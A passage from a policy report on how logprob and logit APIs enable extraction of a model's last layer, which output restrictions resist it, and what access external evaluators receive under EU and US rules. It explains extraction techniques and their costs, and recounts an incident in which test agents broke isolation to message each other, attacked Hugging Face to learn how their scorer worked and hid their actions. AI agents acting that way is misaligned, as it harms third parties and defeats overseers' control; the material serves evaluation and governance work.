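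The other two audits are even further from testing frontier models. Their classifiers have fewer than 1,000 parameters and take five numbers as input, so their hidden layers may preserve the input in a way that a large language model's don't. The ranking of resources could easily differ in an audit for dangerous capabilities or an audit of an agent that works for hours. It already differs among the four language models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access adds 0.21 to the text-only score for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, and Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may not suit another.

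## Which output restrictions stop extraction, and which tests does each one break?

Developers can shorten the list of logprobs they return, restrict logit bias, make the values less precise, or limit how often users can request them. Carlini and colleagues proposed most of these defences in the paper that described their attack, which extracts a model's last layer. The attack fails if an interface has no logit bias, returns only short lists and doesn't score supplied text. Most evaluators can do without logit bias, but short lists and the lack of text scoring rule out many of their tests. Limiting how many values each user receives would protect the last layer and interfere much less with testing, although it wouldn't stop distillation.

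### Shorter lists

On its own, truncating the output to the top few logprobs only slows extraction. If a logit bias affects the returned logprobs, an attacker needs about 25,000 queries to recover a full distribution when the API returns the top 5 logprobs, or about 5,300 when it returns the top 20. Without logit bias, the best known attack is NightVision, which costs about $400,000 to produce a rough estimate of the hidden dimension.

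Truncation also does little to prevent distillation. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* describes an experiment with a small Qwen model whose score on school-level maths problems had risen from 4.0% to 44.6% after further training. The researchers tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the original model.

| What the student learned from | Student's score | Share of the gain recovered |
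|---|---|---|
| Top-k lists for the questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full distributions for the questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

Truncating full distributions made them much less useful for distillation, but a distiller can ask for written solutions instead. The comparison somewhat favours written solutions, because the students trained on full or truncated distributions were given probabilities only for the questions, never for a worked solution. On programming problems, truncation made no clear difference. Students recovered 46% of the gain with top-k lists, 44% with full distributions and all of it with written answers.

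Evaluators can't see the probabilities of tokens missing from the list. In the maths experiment, tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% of the probability on average. This doesn't matter if the answer is a single likely token. For example, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models for ratings from 0 to 5 and reads the probability of each digit from a top-20 list.

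Other tests have to work around missing probabilities. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses top-5 lists and excludes cases from some analyses if the probabilities of the valid answers on the list add up to less than 0.90. This removes the cases in which the model is least certain. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) assigns the same low probability to every supplied token that the model didn't predict. A rare surname and a common synonym then appear equally unlikely, although membership tests depend on telling them apart.

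A short list of top logits can still reveal private information. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes trained on as few as 100 examples recovered attributes of a model's input from its top 20 logits more often than chance.

### Restricting logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues wrote that removing logit bias would be effective, and they knew of no other way to recover full distributions from such an interface. Customers would lose a way to ban words and steer the model's writing. They would also lose the method in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which adapts a closed model to a task by learning a fixed bias for its tokens. Evaluators would mainly lose the ability to look up an answer missing from the list.

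OpenAI's fix is to compute the logprobs before applying the logit bias. Attackers can still use the slower search, which takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues suggest prohibiting the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same query, which has much the same effect.

For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering the output space costs $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without. The second figure seems to use a base-10 logarithm, although the search halves the range at each step. With base 2, the estimate would be about $54,000. At the same price per query, Carlini and colleagues' best search would reduce this to about $7,600, which a competitor could easily afford.

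An evaluator can use the same search for a few answers. Each query halves the range, so 14 queries narrow a range of 100 to 0.006, which is enough to find one token's logprob to within 0.01. This is too slow for tests that score whole texts.

An interface that accepts a bias and returns only the chosen token should also subtract the largest logit from all the others first. Chen and Gong found that this removed the rounding leak that reveals the logits' actual values and didn't change the model's choices in their tests. The subtraction doesn't prevent extraction, though, because the differences between logits are enough to recover the hidden dimension. Chen and Gong's attack used about 98% of its queries on those differences.

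Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens the model must not write, and say that this would prevent their attack. That is true only if the interface computes logprobs before it blocks anything. Otherwise, blocking a token shares its probability among the rest. If the top token's logprob rises from $y$ to $y'$, the blocked token's probability was

$$p = 1 - e^{\,y-y'}$$

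In the four-token model, blocking "Perth" raises the logprob of "Canberra" from −0.4402 to −0.4076, and the formula gives "Perth" a probability of 0.032. With a top-20 list, the attacker can go faster by blocking 19 of the listed tokens and keeping one as a reference, which shows the next 19. If the block-list has no size limit, repeating this reveals the full distribution in about 5,300 queries.

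### Rounding

Storing the model's weights less precisely doesn't stop extraction. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaMA 7B with its weights in 16, 8 and 4 bits, and each time found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

A developer could instead round the logprobs it returns, for example to two decimal places. This would defeat the attack that uses a bias of −1, since that attack depends on tiny changes. But rounding to two places changes each number by at most 0.005, probably too little to conceal the hidden dimension from the reference-token method. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues added 0.1 to half of Mistral 7B's logits, and the dimension was still clearly visible.

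Rounding logprobs to two decimals barely affects the score of a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.09. Rounding does more damage to tests that rank near-certain answers. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have logprobs of about −0.01 and −0.001, and the second rounds to zero, which is also the logprob of complete certainty. Much of the information in Gulati and Wunder's yes-or-no verdicts lay in differences of this size.

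### Noise

If an interface adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every response, the average of $m$ responses to the same prompt has an error of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Averaging 100 repeated queries reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.05. Boyle and colleagues simulated a noise defence on Mistral 7B by adding 2 to the logits of a random half of the tokens. The noise concealed the model's hidden dimension at first, but the defence failed at around 40 repeats. Adding new noise to each query therefore means that extraction requires more queries, but doesn't prevent it. Evaluators have to repeat their measurements too.

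A developer can prevent this averaging by giving the same prompt the same noise every time. In Boyle and colleagues' design, a secret key and the model's last hidden vector determine the noise, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a prompt. Boyle and colleagues also tried averaging over different prompts, which did not reveal the dimension with up to 50 sets of prompts. This is weak evidence for the defense, because averaging different prompts cancels much of the useful signal along with the noise.

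Using many more prompts without averaging might work better. The noise adds about the same variance in every direction, while the model's own logits add variance in only $h$ directions. Chance variation can hide this difference when there are few prompts, but that variation shrinks as more are added. Boyle and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is too few to rule out such an attack.

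Their design could also fail on a commercial service. Small differences in hardware change the hidden vector slightly, and any change produces completely different noise. Repeated queries would then return fresh noise, which an attacker could average out. Boyle and colleagues mention deriving the noise from the prompt's text instead, which avoids this problem.

Simpler kinds of noise don't hide the dimension. Using the same noise for every prompt adds at most one dimension, which the attacker can remove by subtracting the average response. Multiplying each logit by a random number between 1 and 11 damages the model's writing but leaves the dimension visible. Sorting the noise to match the order of the logits also fails, because the sorted noise has nearly the same low-dimensional structure as the logits, so the sorted noise alone reveals the dimension.

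Boyle and colleagues' preferred defence multiplies the logits by a random factor, squeezes the low ones towards zero with the softplus function, and then adds noise. The table compares its effects on Mistral 7B with those of simpler noise. Perplexity here measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Defence | General-knowledge score | Perplexity | KL divergence from the original | Dimension hidden? |
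|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0 | No |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Adding 2 to half of the tokens | 49.3% | 4.49 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | 3.27 | Yes |

The softplus method is the worst of the three defences for an evaluator. On average, it moves half of the probability to different tokens, so the returned numbers no longer describe the original model's confidence. It still looks like the best of the three to someone who reads only the text, because it mostly preserves the order of the most likely tokens.

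In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues report a smaller experiment on GPT-2, ada and babbage. They added noise that stayed the same for each prompt and measured how far the stolen matrix was from the true one. They say this measures the trade-off between usefulness and security, but they plot only the error in the stolen weights, not the harm to users.

Noise that is fixed for each prompt is particularly bad for likelihood tests, because repeating the measurement gives the same wrong number. Suppose each returned logprob has an independent random error of about 0.5. Over a 50-token passage from a book, the total error would typically be about 3.5, so the estimated probability of reproducing the passage could easily be 34 times too high or too low.

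The errors don't all cancel over many texts either. If the developer adds the noise before the softmax, upward errors count for more than downward ones, because the exponential magnifies them. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average logprob by up to 0.5 per token where many words could come next, and by almost nothing where one word is nearly certain. This would bias a membership test that compares predictable texts with unpredictable ones.

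### Query caps, detection and disguise

The attacker needs at least $h$ logits for each prompt, so a developer could limit the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. With top-5 output, Carlini and colleagues suggest a cap of one-fifth of the dimension the developer wants to hide, or 819 queries for a dimension of 4,096. The cap must not depend on the model's real dimension, or it would reveal that dimension. The developer would also have to record and pool every customer's queries, because an attacker can open many accounts, and these records create a privacy risk. The cap would affect few evaluators apart from those who need full distributions.

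Developers can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often beaten this kind of detection. An evaluator who sends thousands of dangerous questions, or slight variations of one prompt, may look like an attacker, so a developer would need to exempt known evaluators. Research lacks formal guarantees that defences work, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025).

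A developer can disguise the hidden dimension by adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding random numbers into them. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. The random numbers must stay the same whenever a prompt is repeated. Otherwise, an attacker who gets full distributions can repeat one prompt, see that the answers vary only in the 256 false directions, and subtract those from the total. This defence barely affects the model's predictions, so it harms few tests, but it mainly protects just one number, the hidden dimension.

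A more thorough change would put a non-linear step inside the last layer. In Carlini and colleagues' version, that layer would need more than 10 billion weights for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary layer with 4,096 dimensions. Other designs avoid the low-dimensional output, but the developer would have to train a new model. Evaluators would also no longer be able to identify a model by the subspace its outputs occupy.

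| Restriction | What it stops | What remains possible | Tests it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k output | Reading the full distribution directly | Extraction, if bias affects logprobs | Text scoring, membership, rare outputs |
| No logit bias | All known precise extraction from short lists | A rough estimate of the dimension for about $400,000 | Looking up unlikely answers |
| Logprobs computed before the bias | Reading boosted tokens | Search at 3.7 queries per logit | Quick look-up of unlikely answers |
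| Bias or logprobs, but not both | The same | The same | The same |
| Block-list instead of bias | Extraction, if logprobs ignore the block | Otherwise, 19 new logits per query with top-20 output | Looking up unlikely answers |
| Rounding to two decimals | Attacks that rely on tiny changes | The reference-token attack, probably | Ranking near-certain answers |
| Fresh noise | Extraction without repeats | Averaging, after about 40 repeats in one test | None outright, but all need repeats |
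| Noise fixed per prompt | Extraction, in small tests | Possibly extraction with many more prompts | Calibration, memorisation, membership |
| Cap on queries per prompt | Collecting $h$ logits for one prompt | Spreading queries over many accounts | Tests that need full distributions |
| Detection | Obvious attacks | Slow or disguised attacks | Safety tests that resemble attacks |
| Disguised dimension | Reading the true dimension | Extracting the layer along with false directions | Few |

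### Counting values instead of queries

A limit on queries is a poor way to prevent extraction, because one query can return a single number or 100,000. To establish that a model has hidden dimension $h$, an attacker needs the logits of at least $h+1$ tokens for each of at least $h+1$ prompts. The number of values is therefore at least

$$(h+1)^2$$

For a dimension of 4,096, an attacker needs 4,097 × 4,097 values, or about 16.8 million. In a table of that size with rank 4,096, the other values determine only the last one, so an attacker with fewer values cannot check a guess at the dimension. Noise and rounding increase the number needed.

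The number of queries varies much more. If each query returns a full distribution, 4,097 are enough, but the attacker needs about 4.2 million if each reveals four new logits and 16.8 million if each returns one. A cap of 10,000 queries would therefore not stop extraction in the first case and would be much stricter than necessary in the last.

Many evaluations need far fewer values than extraction does. For example, a test of 10,000 four-option questions needs 40,000 answer scores. The table assumes the interface returns one total score for each supplied text.

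| Task | Values returned | Compared with 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions with four options | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| All 67,000 minimal pairs in BLiMP | 134,000 | 0.8% |
| Membership scores for 10,000 documents | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Order test with 99 random orders | 100 | Under 0.001% |
| Forecast from 10,000 prompts | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Hourly change check for a year, top-20 output | 175,200 | 1% |
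| Amplification, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens | 40 billion | About 2,400 times |

A developer could give an evaluator a budget of a million values. If the evaluator used all of them for extraction, it would learn only whether the model's dimension was below 1,000, and it is safe to assume that a frontier model's is higher. The same budget would cover 25 multiple-choice tests of 10,000 questions, with four options per question and one value per option. But if the average option had ten tokens and the interface returned a top-20 list for each token, a single test would use 8 million values.

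A single budget must apply for as long as the model keeps the same last layer. If the developer renewed it every month, an evaluator could collect enough values for extraction in 17 months. A new version of the model shouldn't reset the count unless its last layer has changed.

### An interface that only scores text

The simplest way to apply such a budget is an interface that only scores text, returning one total log-probability for each text, with no logit bias and no list of alternative tokens. It would restore multiple-choice scoring, minimal pairs, perplexity and the simpler membership tests, and let evaluators measure the probability of a rare answer they choose.

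Without a cap, this interface would make the extraction attack possible again. An attacker could submit one prompt followed by each of 4,097 different tokens, then do the same for 4,096 other prompts. Refusing to score short texts wouldn't help, because if two long texts differ only in their last token, the difference between their scores is the difference between those two tokens' logits.

Some tests need so many probabilities that the developer has to do the calculation. For amplification, the evaluator needs only the sampled answers and the slope that ALE calculates from their probabilities. For Min-K%++, the developer could return one score per document instead of a mean and standard deviation for every token. For a calibration test, it could return the number of answers, the average confidence and the share correct in each bin, which comes to about 30 numbers for ten bins.

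Every number returned should count towards the budget, including the results of tests the evaluator designs. An evaluator who could submit any formula might request a "statistic" that was just one token's logit. A list of approved statistics would limit this risk, but it would also make unexpected results harder to follow up, since the evaluator couldn't look at the underlying probabilities.

### What a value budget leaves open

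A value budget doesn't limit distillation from text, which recovered 96% of the gain in the maths experiment using only 2,000 solutions. It also doesn't hide which model a product uses. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges of text.

Private training data is harder to protect, because a membership test may need only one score per document. With a budget of a million values, someone could test whether each of a million medical records was used to fine-tune a model. An auditor investigating the developer's use of data needs the same scores, so a cap on the number of values can't stop an attacker without also stopping the auditor. The model's text output alone can also leak training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) counts data as extracted whenever the model writes a protected text, whether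 or not the interface returns probabilities.

Attackers can also combine values from several accounts, because all the values describe the same last layer. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have needed 700 values each to reach the threshold of 16.8 million. The budget therefore suits evaluators whose identity the developer knows, but not the general public. Sixteen evaluators with a million values each would stay just below the threshold even if they pooled their results or one thief stole them all.

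Finally, the evaluator has to trust the developer's calculation, though for likely answers they can check it by sampling text from the public interface. If the developer reports a probability of 0.644 for "Canberra", about 644 of 1,000 samples should give that answer, plus or minus 15 or so. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the same check would take many millions of samples, so false numbers are hardest to detect when the evaluator is looking for rare behaviour.

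## What access do external evaluators get, and what do the rules require?

External evaluators of closed frontier models mostly work from text, which sometimes includes the model's reasoning. The European Union's Code of Practice lists logits among the things an evaluator may need, but lets the developer decide when access is appropriate. Published accounts of recent evaluations rarely mention logits.

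### What the EU Code asks for

The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act (European Commission, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They can also comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

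A developer that signs the Code must have independent external evaluators test each of these models unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, good information security and, if they see confidential material, an agreement to protect it.

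Appendix 3.4 sets out what the developer's own testing teams must receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends those terms to external evaluators. Testers must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" or other raw outputs, and its chains of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The list also includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testers should get enough computing power, engineering help and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

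Developers must consider the security risks of deeper access and take appropriate precautions. This wording suggests protecting the logits while evaluators use them rather than simply refusing access. Another appendix, on protecting unreleased weights, lists limits on the rate of output as one defence against theft, which is similar to the budget of returned values described in the previous section.

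Different terms apply after release, when developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access to logits is not included, so an academic group that tests a released model can expect only text under these terms. The developer may not train on the group's tests without permission, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days.

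### How much "as appropriate" leaves open

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and says that "including" introduces a minimum. A developer therefore can't treat logits in the Code's list of access as only a suggestion, though it can still argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares the Code's terms with the testing of eight companies' models, paraphrases the list with "e.g.", as if it contained only examples.

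The strength of that argument depends on the test. An evaluator trying to rule out a very rare dangerous answer has a good case for logprobs, because plain sampling takes many attempts and the Code mentions large enough samples as one sign of a rigorous evaluation. The developer could easily defend refusing logprobs for long agent tests, where they add little.

The phrase "or other forms of raw model outputs" is also unclear. It presumably covers logprobs, but the Code doesn't specify how many tokens at each position must have them, or whether evaluators can get logprobs for text they supply. A developer could return only the top five logprobs at each position and claim to have met the requirement.

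Goyal and colleagues say companies resist deeper access mainly because of trade secrets and privacy. Last-layer extraction and membership tests on private fine-tuning data show that both concerns have some basis. The Code allows for both concerns but doesn't say how a developer should weigh them against the benefit of a better test.

It does require developers to send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, before putting a model on the market. The report must describe the access given to both internal teams and external evaluators. If only the internal teams had logits, the office could ask why. The public may never see that comparison, because developers are required to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

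Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, seek access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have another year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), so Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, is exempt from enforcement until August 2027.

These powers belong to the Commission, so they don't give an evaluator a right to logits that a developer refuses to share. A recall would also be far too severe a response to a dispute about logprobs. Requests for information are probably more useful, because a developer that expects to explain its decisions has a reason to make better ones.

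### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to make the Code's terms more concrete by proposing three access levels and matching each to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Model access | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Text, chains of thought, versions from different points in training, versions without safety training, the option to turn off safety filters | At least 20 business days |
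| AL2 | State of the art | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, the safety filters' responses | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative methods | Full access to logits, activations, gradients and safety filters, fine-tuning with a custom loss | More than 20 business days |

Developers also disclose more information at the higher levels, such as how they ran their own tests (AL2) or what their training data contained (AL3). The proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit an even larger jump in capability, especially if the release decision depends on the results.

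This scheme has no level at which an evaluator can read logits but not change them. Charnock and colleagues count reading logits as grey-box access and describe AL2 as the grey-box level, but AL2's list includes log-probabilities and not logits. Logits first appear in AL3, where the evaluator can also change them.

A full set of logprobs is as useful as the logits, so this gap matters less than how many logprobs the evaluator gets, which AL2 doesn't specify. Charnock and colleagues define this kind of access as seeing the log-probabilities of output tokens, so a developer could comply by returning one number for each token the model writes. A requirement for text scoring would help evaluators much more than a requirement for "logprobs".

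If AL1 is the minimum that signatories to the Code must provide, as the proposal argues, a developer can comply without giving evaluators any logprobs. Part of the proposal's reasoning is that black-box access appears to be best practice because companies already provide it, so companies help set the standard by which they are judged.

The case for counting logprobs as part of the "state of the art" has a related weakness, which is that it relies on a precedent from 2023, when OpenAI let users see them. OpenAI and Google have since stopped returning logprobs for many of their best models, so a developer might claim that the state of the art no longer includes them. That would be a poor reading of the Code, which defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Good results with logprobs on open-weight models should therefore count, even if no company offers logprobs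 for its closed models.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is only one interpretation of the Code. They warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply. But they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because developers can control the remaining risks with restricted interfaces and confidentiality agreements. This seems right for logprobs, provided the developer also caps the values it returns, because a named organisation has much more to lose from attempting extraction than an anonymous customer does.

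### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, as setting minimum operating conditions that include "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators see system prompts, information about training and the developer's own results where these are relevant, and that they be able to fine-tune the model if customers can.

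This test of sufficiency is more useful to an evaluator than a fixed list, because someone who has agreed to measure calibration from token probabilities can't do it without them. But the developer can avoid the obligation by declining to have that property evaluated. The passages that Charnock and colleagues cite also don't mention logits.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These levels are separate from the three access levels above.

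| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
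| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, auditors would get access to model internals in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of confidence it aims for. Logits alone can't support a high level of confidence, since a dishonest developer could send false numbers or numbers from another model. The proposal also aims for audit findings to lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. Logits could help with this, since tracking logprobs is an inexpensive way to notice that a model has changed.

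### What evaluators have received

Little has been published about the access external evaluators get. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the evaluation reports that companies and evaluators had published by January 2026. They found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, and that none had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

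The table combines cases from that survey with the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). "Not mentioned" means that these accounts of the access don't refer to logits or logprobs, so the developer may still have provided them.

| Evaluators | Subject | Access described | Time | Logits or logprobs |
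|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Testing before release | A week or less | Not mentioned |
| METR | An OpenAI model, 2025 | Chains of thought, and OpenAI's assurance that its own results did not contradict METR's | Not given | Not mentioned |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several versions of safety filters, their scores and details of their design | Not given | Not mentioned |
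| METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Transcripts with chains of thought, the agents' messages, talks with staff | Six days on site | Not mentioned |

The scores in the third row come from filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Each score is a filter's rating of how suspicious a text is, and doesn't reveal the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

Evaluators of Claude would have needed a special arrangement to see any logprobs, because Anthropic has never offered them to customers. Evaluators of some OpenAI and Google models could have gotten them through the public interface, so a report that describes only special access may omit logprobs the evaluators used. Evaluators could state in one sentence of each report whether they had logprobs, for how many tokens, and whether they could get logprobs for text they supplied.

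Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the Code, but its evaluators had only a week. That is about a quarter of the Code's 20 business days, and less than even AL1, the lowest of the three access levels, allows. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had a week, but that model came out before the Code. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 days.

Evaluators with so little time can usually run existing tests but not design new ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that logprobs could partly make up for the lack of time by reducing the number of samples needed, though that would help little with the long agent tests that take up much of an evaluator's week.

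### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

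Wijk and Cotra of METR investigated with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, covering the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

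The agreed review period began on 26 June, according to Wijk and colleagues, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

Within these limits, the access was generous. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol was a compromise because it had taken part in the incident. The investigators found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

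The investigators couldn't query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test the model's behaviour directly.

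With a working copy, the investigators could have replayed a transcript up to the point where an agent discovered the others, changed one detail, and counted how often it joined in. This might have shown whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, one of the questions left out of the agreement. Logprobs would have helped a little with choices the model rarely made. But the agents reasoned at length before they acted, so repeated runs would have provided most of the evidence, and losing the ability to query the model was a much more serious limitation than lacking logits.

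OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, these cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings. Any evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill faces the same pressure, whatever data the developer provides.

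### Rules and commitments in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, would not have given the investigators more access. It requires developers to publish safety information and report certain incidents, but it doesn't entitle outside evaluators to test a model. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

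A bill in Congress goes further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of outside review:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
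| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | Ongoing assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate, by a licensed organisation |
| Access | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same, without redactions |
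| Security limits | May include reading on site and bans on copying or taking notes | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |

Neither tier mentions logits, weights or even the right to query a model. The word "systems" could cover all of these, but an auditor would have to show that they were reasonably necessary. That would be difficult for an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own procedures.

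The licensed organisations would have a stronger claim to logprobs. To get a licence, they would have to submit a plan listing their benchmarks and methods, and the government would have to find it adequate. If an approved plan included text scoring, a developer could hardly argue that logprobs were unnecessary. The organisation would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so a refusal would at least be recorded. These assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

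Within 180 days of the bill's passage, a Commerce Department official would have to set minimum requirements for the assessments, and could include logprob access in them. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the bill would create a single national standard to prevent differing state rules, so it might displace parts of laws like SB 53.

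The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline concerns access to models, so a company could meet the first one while giving its auditor only documents.

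## Could graded or time-limited logit access serve both sides?

Graded access could probably give evaluators most of the probabilities they need without exposing the model's last layer of weights, as long as the developer limits how many numbers it returns. Time limits alone would do little to prevent this extraction, because someone who receives full distributions can finish the attack in minutes. Time limits are more useful against stolen keys and forgotten accounts.

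### Proposals for controlled access

Most proposals build on structured access, which the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should keep users from copying the system or doing harm with it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the safety literature, interviewed researchers, and proposed a separate research interface. It would let trusted researchers read logits, choose how the model samples tokens, fine-tune the model, and keep using old versions. Each project would get the least access it needs, and a board independent of the company's own research would decide on applications.

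The interface's designers left out activations and weights because these are very sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. They found that many evaluations needed only text, provided that researchers could automate their queries. This supports starting with text and adding logits where a test requires them. The weakness of a research interface is that the logits end up on the researcher's computer, beyond the developer's control.

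Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which remote auditors could run deeper analyses without receiving the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a service of this kind, which runs researchers' experiments on a large shared model. The service works only with open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study GPT or Claude.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes that evaluators run their programs remotely on an isolated system that restricts each program's queries, logs its activity and controls what it can send out. Tlaie and Farrell see most promise in secure enclaves, sections of a computer that even its operator can't read. An enclave could hide the logits from the evaluator and the test from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in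 a trial of this technology, but only with small models not in commercial use. For now, an evaluator of a frontier model would have to trust the developer not to look at the tests.

Brundage and colleagues also describe a "low-tech" path, in which the developer screens the auditors, divides sensitive information among them, and has them work on its premises or on monitored company devices. Companies already use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets before a merger. Casper and colleagues add that on-site work is more flexible than an interface and makes leaks less likely. They also argue that auditors may be a smaller risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

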